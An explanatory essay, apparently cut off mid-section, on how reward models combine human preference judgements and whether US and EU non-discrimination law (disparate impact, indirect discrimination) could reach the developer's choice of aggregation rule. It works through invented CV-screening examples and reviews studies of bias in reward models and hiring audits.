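# Non-discrimination law and the design of reward models

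## How reward models combine human judgements, and what discrimination law asks

A reward model is a machine-learning system that scores the answers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train the reward model on comparisons, in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. People disagree about which answers are better, so the developer has to combine many judgements into one score. The aggregation rule is the developer's method for doing this. It covers whom to ask, how to combine their judgements and how much weight to give each one.

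Non-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and some other bodies from treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age, disability or religion. In the United States and the European Union, it also covers some rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group more than others. Legislatures wrote it with decisions about people in mind, such as refusing someone a job or loan. An aggregation rule instead settles disagreements among raters, perhaps a year before anyone uses the system, and often at a different company from the one that rejects an applicant. The law may apply only to what the finished system does to people, and not to the choice of aggregation rule.

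### From comparisons to a score

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips a second or two long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to their answers. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same idea to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. The approach is old for the field, but it is well documented and later methods build on it.

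About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The researchers then sampled four to nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them; a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. They used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. No person rated answers during this stage, so the raters' opinions reached the language model only through the score.

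The link between votes and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Here r(a) is the score of answer a. Only differences between scores matter, and r(a) − r(b) equals the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that a rater picks a over b. The difference is 0 when raters split evenly and about 1 when 73% of them pick a. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the points gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Developers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still trains reward models with this objective.

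The formula contains a single r for everybody, so it can represent disagreement only as error. If 42% of raters picked the other answer, the formula treats their choices as mistakes about the same r. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) describes the assumption as a common ground truth that people perceive with noise, and argues that it breaks down where they hold different values. Unlike the winner of a chess game, the more respectful of two answers may not be a matter of fact.

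Raters' disagreements are mostly not slips. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found diverging preferences in 39% of one and 24% of the other. Things like length, complexity or an ambiguous request influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements. Reward models trained on the same data favoured one answer about as decisively where raters had split as where they had agreed. (Most of these quarrels, it should be said, were over verbosity and layout, which no court will care about.)

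*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters disagree, the formula ranks answers by Borda count, given enough evenly sampled comparisons. Under this old voting rule, an answer's standing is the average share of votes it wins against the alternatives. The paper treats the rater's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the vote but never enters the model. Its example is an invented college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. When asked, most say they would rather see something other than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and hurts poorer students a lot.

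The developer cannot always tell afterwards how the raters disagreed. A 58 to 42 split looks the same whether every rater leans slightly one way or two camps disagree sharply. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a formal result that pairwise votes alone cannot reveal the types of rater behind them, and that the developer would need rankings of three or more answers. Records of who cast which vote would also help, where they exist.

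### The choices inside an aggregation rule

Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They chose them partly by how well they identified sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. They said they wanted a group sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. But choosing people who agree with the researchers also favours those who share the researchers' taste, before any judgements are combined.

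At OpenAI, researchers wrote the guidelines for the contractors and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledge in their paper that the result reflects their own preferences as well as those of the contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Raters' judgements of the same pair can be combined before the reward model is fitted, and fitting the model then combines judgements across all pairs. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had one rater each, to save money, so their judgements were combined only in the fitting. Where several people judge the same pair, Zhang and colleagues describe a majority vote as standard practice. A developer can instead average the ratings, keep every one of them, or discard the items on which raters disagree, treating disagreement as noise. The original release of HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets Zhang and colleagues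 studied, left out samples with high disagreement.

These options lead to different models. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on answers to gender-related prompts, then trained seven small language models on five versions of the data. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the untrained model.

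| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | −0.039 |

Raters disagreed on about 85% of items, so the consensus version had far less data to learn from, and that alone could explain much of its poor performance. But averaging and majority voting both reduce each item to one label, and the gap between them is still large. The experiment also used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The results still bear on reward models because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the technique has the same aggregation problem, in that it also lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

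The last choice is how much weight to give each judgement. It is the easiest to overlook, because developers who set no weights are still choosing to count every judgement equally, which gives the most influence to whoever supplies the most judgements. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, warns that high-volume raters dominate the training data for language models. Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers may want to give more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

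A developer could reply that majority rule is the principled option, citing *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The paper shows that the usual training respects pairwise majorities under realistic conditions, with at most one rater per comparison, and that taking a majority vote on each comparison secures this more generally. But a rule can follow the majority faithfully and still never give a consistent minority what it wants. The same paper proposes a separate criterion for fairness between groups, group preference matching, which standard training fails. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

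Some parts of the process no longer use human raters. In constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its verdicts train the reward model in place of human votes (TDWI, 2026). Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the current set of principles "plays a crucial role in our training process", and Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that its uses include ranking responses. Other developers reuse existing reward models; *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a public one and collects no new human labels. Generative reward models, the subject of *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), write out an evaluation as part of reaching a verdict.

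Such systems still depend on choices about how to combine judgements, but those choices are made earlier. Developers pick a judge model instead of recruiting raters, and draft principles instead of writing guidelines. If they borrow a reward model, it reflects the judgements collected for another project and the way that project combined them. This makes it harder for a lawyer to find out who chose what than if the developers had used 40 contractors.

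### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer is training an assistant that screens CVs for employers. Raters see a CV with two assessments of it and pick the better one. Assessments in style X mark the applicant down for features of African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, while those in style Y do not. Group A, 80% of the raters, prefers X 70% of the time. Group B, the remaining 20%, consists of Black raters and prefers X 10% of the time. The figures are invented.

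The pooled share of votes for X is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, which gives a Bradley-Terry gap of ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32 in favour of X. If each group counts for half instead, the share for X becomes (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.40, and the gap is ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41. The reward model now favours Y, although no rater has changed a judgement. X wins only when group A holds more than two thirds of the weight.

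Other rules push the other way. Suppose three raters, drawn at random from the same pool, judge every pair.

| Aggregation rule | Share for X | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pool every vote | 58% | 0.32 |
| Majority of three raters | 62% | 0.49 |
| Keep only unanimous trios | 72% | 0.97 |
| Equal weight to each group | 40% | −0.41 |

Treating disagreement as noise and discarding every comparison where someone dissented triples the gap and removes 73% of the comparisons.

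The effect of a gap of 0.32 depends on how hard the developer trains the assistant against the reward model. With a drift penalty like InstructGPT's, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e raised to the power gap/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If the assistant starts out using both styles equally and β is 1, it ends up using X in 58% of assessments, the same share as the raters' votes. If β is 0.1, it uses X in 96% of them, whereas with equal group weights it would use X in about 2%. Actual training stops short of the optimum, and real answers differ in much more than one feature, but a modest majority among raters can still turn into near-uniform behaviour.

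Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that models should adapt to each user instead of to an average that matches nobody. That may well be right for a chatbot, but it does little for the job applicant, because the user of a CV-screening assistant is the employer. Stanford separates direct users, who supply the preferences, from affected parties, who live with the results. The applicant is an affected party whichever rule the developer picks.

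### Two kinds of discrimination

US discrimination law works sector by sector and has no general ban on unfair outcomes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers housing, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability in several settings. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter for readers in machine learning, identifies two main doctrines across these laws.

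Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as rejecting a job candidate because she is a woman. Employers rarely admit to this, so courts also accept indirect proof. In one common framework, the candidate shows that she was qualified and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside her protected group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, and she can try to prove that the reason is a pretext.

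Disparate impact means that a neutral practice falls harder on a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The US Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had introduced aptitude tests for better jobs on the day Title VII took effect. Everyone took the same tests, but Black workers failed them far more often, which the Court attributed to unequal schooling. The company lost because it could not show that the tests measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claimant now begins by showing the disparity, and the employer may respond with a business justification. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another way to serve the same aim with a smaller disparity.

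EU law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which corresponds to disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination, which corresponds to disparate impact but has its own tests of disadvantage and justification.

The screening assistant in the example looks like a case for the second doctrine in either system. Style X penalises a way of writing, which is neutral on its face, but the penalty mostly affects Black applicants. The parallel with *Griggs* is incomplete because Duke Power's workers took the tests themselves, whereas applicants never encounter the aggregation rule directly. The rule turns raters' votes into a reward gap, which shapes the assistant's style. That style lowers an applicant's score, and an employer may or may not act on the score.

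Technical writers use the legal vocabulary more loosely than this. Stanford applies the term disparate impact to an assistant that helps some groups of users less well than others. That may be unfair, but a court would ask which statute covers it, and there may be none. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* gives an example close to reward models. Ride-hailing platforms dismiss drivers based on pooled passenger ratings, which may well reflect prejudice, yet avoid liability under Title VII, which binds employers, employment agencies and labour unions. A company that trains reward models is not obviously any of these in relation to people who apply for jobs with its customers.

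### The claim in five premises

The claim that discrimination law reaches the aggregation rule itself, and not just the decisions of the finished system, can be set out like this:

1. **Disadvantage.** The finished system leaves members of a protected group worse off in a way the law counts, such as a lost job or worse terms on a loan.
2. **Practice.** The aggregation rule is a rule, criterion or procedure that a claimant can identify and challenge as the source of that disadvantage.
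3. **Responsible party.** Someone with a legal duty towards the people affected chose the rule or is answerable for it.
4. **No adequate justification.** The rule does not serve a legitimate aim well enough to excuse the disparity, or a less discriminatory way of combining the judgements would have served that aim too.
5. **Cause.** The claimant can prove that the rule produced the disadvantage, as distinct from the base model, the raters' own opinions or the way the employer used the system.

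The claim depends on all five premises. If the second or fifth fails, a rejected applicant may still have a good case against the employer over the screening itself, but the developer's choice of rule would be only background to that case. Even if a claimant establishes every premise, the remedy could be a problem. In the example, correcting the disparity meant weighting votes by the voter's race, which a court might itself regard as disparate treatment.

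## Which group disparities have been measured, and which the law counts

A claim against an aggregation rule has to start by identifying people whom the finished system leaves worse off. Writers on reward models often fail to distinguish three kinds of disadvantage. A group's raters can be outvoted during training. Members of the group can get worse answers when they use the finished chatbot. Or an employer or lender can use the model to assess applications and reject theirs.

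Machine-learning researchers divide such harms into allocative and representational. Allocative harm is the loss of a job, loan, home or service, or worse terms for one. Representational harm arises when a system's language stereotypes or demeans a group, or serves it worse, without affecting who gets these things or on what terms. Discrimination statutes mostly cover allocative harm, because they list transactions such as hiring, lending and letting. Being outvoted by other raters is not obviously either kind of harm, though it may lead to both.

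### Raters on the losing side

The most direct experiment on outvoting, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), used 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred answers of 20 to 35 words, another preferred 60 to 90 words, and the third preferred a technical, formal style. Each rater followed the group's preference 80 or 85% of the time, and together they produced 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers fitted one reward model to all the comparisons and a separate one to each of three clusters that an algorithm found in the data, then tested both approaches against raters they had held back.

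| Group | Agreement, one reward model | Agreement, separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| "Majority" group | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| "Minority" group 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Minority" group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The pooled model, a logistic regression, did worse than chance on a two-way choice, so some of the improvement may reflect a weak starting point as much as a fairer procedure. The paper calls one group the majority, although all three had 20 raters. After the separation, that group was predicted least accurately, so the remaining gap of 9.6 points is the reverse of the original one. None of the groups had a specified race, sex or age, and the paper did not train a language model. The result shows that pooling conflicting tastes can make a reward model much worse at predicting some groups than others.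 It does not show whether a protected group would be among those predicted worse, or whether any decision would change.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with 60 real demographic groups, using 493 questions from US opinion polls. Each reward model scored every possible reply to each question. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the reward model were a population answering the poll, and measured how far they were from each group's replies. How closely they matched depended mainly on the reward model. The ranking of groups by closeness was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between reward models.

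The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme politics ranked low. Most critics of AI companies would not have guessed this order, and part of it may be an artefact. If a reward model barely separates possible replies, its scores convert to nearly even percentages, which resemble the answers of whichever groups are most divided among themselves.

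The reward models largely agreed on how to rank income groups (a correlation of 0.91) and political parties (0.83), which discrimination law mostly leaves unprotected. They agreed much less on ethnic groups (0.3), which the law protects. Age is an exception, because the correlation was 0.8 even though the law protects age in employment. But Elle compared finished reward models and did not vary who voted or how the votes were pooled, so we cannot conclude from the ranking that the badly matched groups were outvoted.

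Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model, and some of the reward model's preferences come from that starting model rather than from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, where they had ten leading reward models score single words as replies to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, like "love", while those built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about achievement and independence, like "freedom".

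The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed during training, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and with a third starting model, Qwen, a gap remained even then. The experiment involved no protected groups, and a preference for the word "freedom" is not a legal disparity. But the finding weakens the inference that when a reward model's scores conflict with a group's preferences, the group was outvoted in the comparison data.

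Being outvoted is rarely a legal injury. US and EU law protects people as applicants, employees, borrowers, tenants and customers, and neither system gives anyone a right to equal influence over a training run. Gopinadh and colleagues use the term "procedural fairness", which reasonably describes what their minority groups lacked in moral terms but is not a statutory test. A rater might have a claim if a developer refused to hire her, or paid her less, because of her race, but that would be an ordinary dispute about her own work. It would be a stretch to call the weight of her votes a term of employment, and doing so would not help the people who later depend on the model.

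### Users who get worse answers

The best-studied case of unequal service involves African American Language, the variety of English in the earlier CV example. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) converted a standard test for reward models into African American Language, using rules of grammar and spelling that speakers of the dialect had checked. Each item in the test has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. All 17 reward models they tested picked the better answer less often after the conversion, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

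In one item, a user asks where to have a sick dog put down. For the mainstream version of the question, a reward model chose the sympathetic answer that suggested talking to a vet, but for the dialect version it chose a flat refusal.

The researchers also kept the prompt in dialect and compared a dialect answer with a mainstream one. Every reward model scored the mainstream answer higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85, so training on these scores would push a chatbot to answer dialect speakers in mainstream English. It is not clear that this is a harm, because in a survey that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that did not.

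The converted text may also exaggerate the problem. When the researchers used pairs in which people had written both versions, nine reward models scored the dialect higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no clear difference. (These texts were mostly social media posts without any prompt, which is not what reward models usually score.)

Results for more recent reward models are even more mixed. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran ten of them on reasoning problems, pairing one correct answer with the problem in standard English and then in dialect. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently, but the differences were small. The dialect version scored lower on algorithm problems and slightly higher on logic and planning. This evidence does not support a general claim that reward models penalise African American Language. The finished language models were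 more consistent, losing about 3 percentage points of accuracy when the question was in dialect. They lost less when Elle scrambled letters or translated the question into another language.

Comparisons of average scores need particular care. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, gave eight leading reward models 2,000 research paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields, and treated the fields as occupational groups. For every model, average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. The paper describes this as group unfairness in all the reward models, but neither US federal non-discrimination law nor the EU directives protect people on the basis of occupation.

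There is also a technical objection, which applies beyond this one paper. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that a developer could add a constant to every score under one prompt without affecting the fitting, because the fitting compares only answers to the same prompt. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, also compares only answers to the same prompt. A lower average score for economics abstracts therefore does not, by itself, lead a language model to write worse economics. Song and colleagues measure the size of the unfairness by dividing the largest gap by the average score. Their results run from about 10% to 263%, with a negative value for one reward model, as one would expect from scores with an arbitrary zero.

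The same caution applies to the small dialect gaps on reasoning problems, where the prompt changed but the answer did not. It does not apply to the 4-point drop in accuracy or the preference for mainstream answers, because both findings come from comparing answers to the same prompt.

Worse answers can count in law only if a statute covers the service. In the EU, the Racial Equality Directive covers goods and services as well as jobs, and another directive does so for sex. EU rules on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation cover only employment, although many member states go further. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of AI pricing that makes people of a certain racial background pay more, which could be indirect discrimination. Giving a group less accurate answers for the same subscription fee is fairly similar.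 A drop in a reward model's accuracy is less similar, because customers buy the chatbot and never see the reward model.

US federal law is narrower. Title II of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and a general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit easily into that list. Section 1981, a statute from 1866, covers contracts of all kinds but bans only intentional race discrimination. An American who gets worse answers because of how she writes probably has no federal claim, unless the chatbot is part of a service that a statute covers, such as bank lending or home rental.

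### What a model writes about people

Legal scholars have looked more closely at what chatbots write about groups. *Generative Discrimination* (2024), a chapter on EU law by Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Mittelstadt and Wachter, divides discriminatory output into two broad kinds. The first is demeaning and abusive content, which can do harm in a single answer. One of the chapter's examples is Luminous, a German model that completed "Muslims are" with "the enemies of humanity". The second is inadequate representation, which appears only across many answers, as when a model describes mostly men in well-paid jobs and mostly women in badly paid ones.

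Some abusive output may amount to harassment, which EU law defines as unwanted conduct, related to a protected characteristic, that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile environment. Unbalanced output is harder to address under existing law because each answer may be unobjectionable on its own. Hacker and colleagues class it as a legally hard case, along with harmful stereotypes and misclassification. They argue that the categories of direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and harassment are sometimes inadequate for what generative AI does. They want legislators to address such intangible harms expressly and to require testing and audits.

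Aggregation rules are more likely to produce unbalanced output than abusive output. As in the worked example, hard training can amplify a modest majority. If most raters mildly favour the familiar picture of a surgeon or a cleaner, the finished model may show little else, even though no rater asked for that. Reward models for image generators already have this bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that their scores vary with the race and gender of the people pictured, in patterns that follow real-world demographics more than image quality.

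The results for text are mixed. In Elle's 2025 tests of seven reward models, one favoured the stereotyped sentence for every demographic group and others showed little or no preference, but all seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups.

A claimant would also have to say who had suffered the disadvantage, though EU law is somewhat flexible on this point. In *Feryn* (2008), the EU Court of Justice found direct discrimination in an employer's public statement that it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, even though no victim had been identified. But that employer was announcing how it would treat real applicants. A chatbot's tendency to portray surgeons as men is not such an announcement, so a court would probably treat it differently.

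### Dialect, nationality, culture and political opinion

Much of the technical literature measures disparities between groups that no discrimination statute mentions. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) distinguishes legal systems with closed, open and hybrid lists of protected characteristics. The EU directives and the main US federal statutes have closed lists. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list, which ends in "other status", but *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the Convention does not directly regulate discrimination in the private sector.

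Dialect is on neither of the closed lists. It can still matter as a neutral feature in a claim of disparate impact or indirect discrimination. In 1979 a federal court in Michigan ordered the Ann Arbor school district to take account of children's "Black English", but the court relied on an education statute about language barriers, and no equivalent statute covers CV screening.

Dialect is an imperfect stand-in for race because a gap between dialects shrinks when measured between racial groups. Suppose a screening tool advances 50% of applicants who write in mainstream English and 30% of those whose writing shows dialect features, and that these features appear in 30% of Black applicants' CVs and 2% of everyone else's. The tool then advances 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 44% of Black applicants and 49.6% of the others, so a gap of 20 percentage points by dialect becomes a gap of 5.6 points by race.

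In this invented example, the ratio between the two rates is 0.89. The tool would pass the rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, which treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Courts also consider statistical significance, which a large employer's data might well show. An experiment on dialect therefore cannot replace an experiment on race, even if it finds a large penalty for dialect.

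Discrimination law protects nationality only in part. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on nationality and, as *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) notes, requires respect for cultural, religious and linguistic diversity. But the Charter mainly binds public bodies, and the Racial Equality Directive expressly excludes differences in treatment based on nationality. US employment law bars discrimination by national origin, but the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that national origin does not include citizenship.

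Culture appears on neither closed list. It could serve as evidence of ethnic origin or religion, but the Court of Justice has been strict about such inferences. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a case about a car loan, it held that a person's country of birth does not establish ethnic origin on its own. A finding that a reward model scores "Western" answers higher would need much more evidence to count as a finding about an ethnic group.

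Political opinion is an even weaker basis for a claim against a private company. The Charter lists it, but the EU directives do not, and US federal law generally lets private employers consider it, though some states limit this. So although the stable ranking of party groups is one of the polling experiment's clearest results, it is among the least useful in court.

### Jobs and loans

Rejected applicants can most easily claim a disadvantage that the law recognises. The best-known warning about language models that judge people came from Hofmann and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that the models they tested described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was strongest in the newer models of the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had learned from human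 feedback. That feedback seems to have taught the models to avoid saying certain things about race without changing how they judged speech.

Those models are now several generations old, and there is newer evidence on hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. The two applications in a pair were identical except for a name that sounded Black or White, and the model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. A similar test compared men's and women's names on 13 of the models. The table shows the differences in the rate of yes answers, in percentage points, for six of the models.

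| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favours White names | 1.92, favours men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | none detected | 5.80, favours women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favours Black names | 2.12, favours women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37, favours Black names | none detected |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67, favours Black names | 0.18, favours women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none detected | none detected |

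GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only model to favour White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training explain the reversal. This is plausible, but they compared finished models, so they could not test it.

Other audits of gender have also found bias against men in hiring. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes one in which seven of ten models were biased against male candidates in at least one industry. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found models up to three times more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, yet some recommended paying women about 89 cents for each dollar they recommended for men. A woman assessed by such a system could have an advantage in hiring and still have a good complaint about her salary.

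Favouring a historically disadvantaged group does not exempt any of these disparities from the law. Title VII protects men and White applicants too, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not need extra evidence to bring a disparate treatment claim. The small size of a gap is more of an obstacle to a claim, but its effect depends on how many applicants are selected overall. A gap of 3 percentage points makes little difference if a model advances half of all applicants. In the 2004 field experiment on which Gao and colleagues partly modelled theirs, callbacks were so rare that a gap of 3.2 percentage points meant résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks.

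Averages can also hide disadvantages to particular groups. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises an audit with more than 360,000 randomised CVs in which leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. The two effects would partly cancel in a single figure for race. A Black man might then struggle to bring a claim in the EU, where the Court of Justice held in *Parris* (2016) that a combination of characteristics cannot support a discrimination claim if neither does so alone. Some US courts have been more receptive to claims based on combined characteristics.

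The audits with swapped names are also limited evidence about aggregation rules. If a model accepts a CV under one name and rejects the same CV under another, that looks more like disparate treatment than disparate impact. Disparate impact concerns outcomes for actual applicants, whose CVs differ in schooling, career breaks and writing style. A model could treat every pair of names alike and still reject Black applicants more often because of one of those differences. For the same reason, the reversal found by Gao and colleagues does not refute the older finding about dialect. A name is close to an explicit label, and the earlier models already responded positively to explicit labels.

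Passing one kind of test is generally weak evidence that a system does not discriminate. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) presents four case studies in which a discriminatory system could still look acceptable under common bias tests. Human reviewers may not catch the problem either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* also describes an experiment with 528 people, in which participants screening CVs followed a biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

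Most of this work measures either rewards or decisions. Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, traced the effect from rewards to decisions. They kept the answers identical and changed only the word in the prompt that gave a person's race or gender. Skywork, a widely used reward model, gave the higher score under the "white" prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the "male" prompt in 74%. Most of that difference is a constant that cancels out in training. The rest remains because the reward model also scored answers higher when a language model had written them for the group named in the prompt. Training therefore encourages different answers for different groups.

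The researchers next trained a small language model that they had kept almost neutral by starting it on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. After 1,000 steps of ordinary training against the Skywork scores, its answers were more helpful but also differed more by race and gender on hypothetical yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Training methods designed to prevent this slowed the growth of the gap but did not stop it.

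This is good evidence that a reward model can widen disparities in the kind of decision the law covers. But the decisions were hypothetical, and the model was far smaller than commercial models. The experiment also used only one finished reward model, so the wider disparities could come from Skywork's raters, the underlying language model or the way the developers combined the votes. Showing that the aggregation rule was responsible would require repeating the training with the same votes combined differently.

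## Whether an aggregation rule is a practice the law can examine

Suppose the developer sells the CV-screening assistant from the earlier example, trained on the pooled votes, to an employer with 625 applicants for a trainee programme. The assistant advances 200 of the 500 white applicants (40%) and 30 of the 125 Black applicants (24%). These figures are also invented. A rejected Black applicant has lost the kind of opportunity that both US and EU law protect, but she must also identify what caused the loss. She could blame the employer's use of the assistant, the assistant's marking down of dialect, or the developer's decision to count every rater's vote equally. Lawyers know how to argue about an employer's use of a screening tool, but it is much less clear that they could challenge the vote-counting itself.

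### How large the gap has to be

US agencies and courts start by comparing selection rates. Here the ratio is 24/40, or 0.60, so the employer fails the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum of 0.80.

Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. The assistant advanced 230 of 625 applicants overall, or 36.8%. At that rate about 46 Black applicants would have gone through, and only 30 did. The usual calculation expresses the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how far luck alone tends to move the result:

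$$\frac{0.40 - 0.24}{\sqrt{0.368 \times 0.632 \times \left(\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{125}\right)}} \approx 3.3$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 1,100 rounds of hiring. Many courts start to treat a gap as meaningful at around two standard deviations.

The two measures can disagree. With a fifth as many applicants and the same selection rates (40 of 100 and 6 of 25), the ratio is still 0.60, but the gap is only 1.5 standard deviations. With ten times as many applicants as in the original example and rates of 40% and 34%, the ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is 3.9 standard deviations. The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates when a system advances most applicants. A system that advances 98% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants passes with a ratio of 0.82, although it rejects Black applicants at ten times the rate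 of white applicants.

Neither number is conclusive. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote that the four-fifths rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for courts, and that the US Supreme Court had never treated any particular number of standard deviations as decisive.

The rule, which appears in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, may also soon lose its official status. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded in June that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. OPM, the government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules.

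The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind the interpretive part of the Guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. On the EEOC's timetable, the Guidelines stay in force until January, though with little official support. As the National Law Review notes, Title VII has not changed, and private claimants and state agencies can still rely on it. They can also still calculate ratios and standard deviations, whose logic never depended on the Guidelines.

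### What a US claimant has to identify

Under Title VII, in section 2000e-2(k) of the U.S. Code, a claimant must show that the respondent "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". If she challenges several practices, she must show that each one causes a disparity. But if she can show that the elements of the respondent's decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as a single practice.

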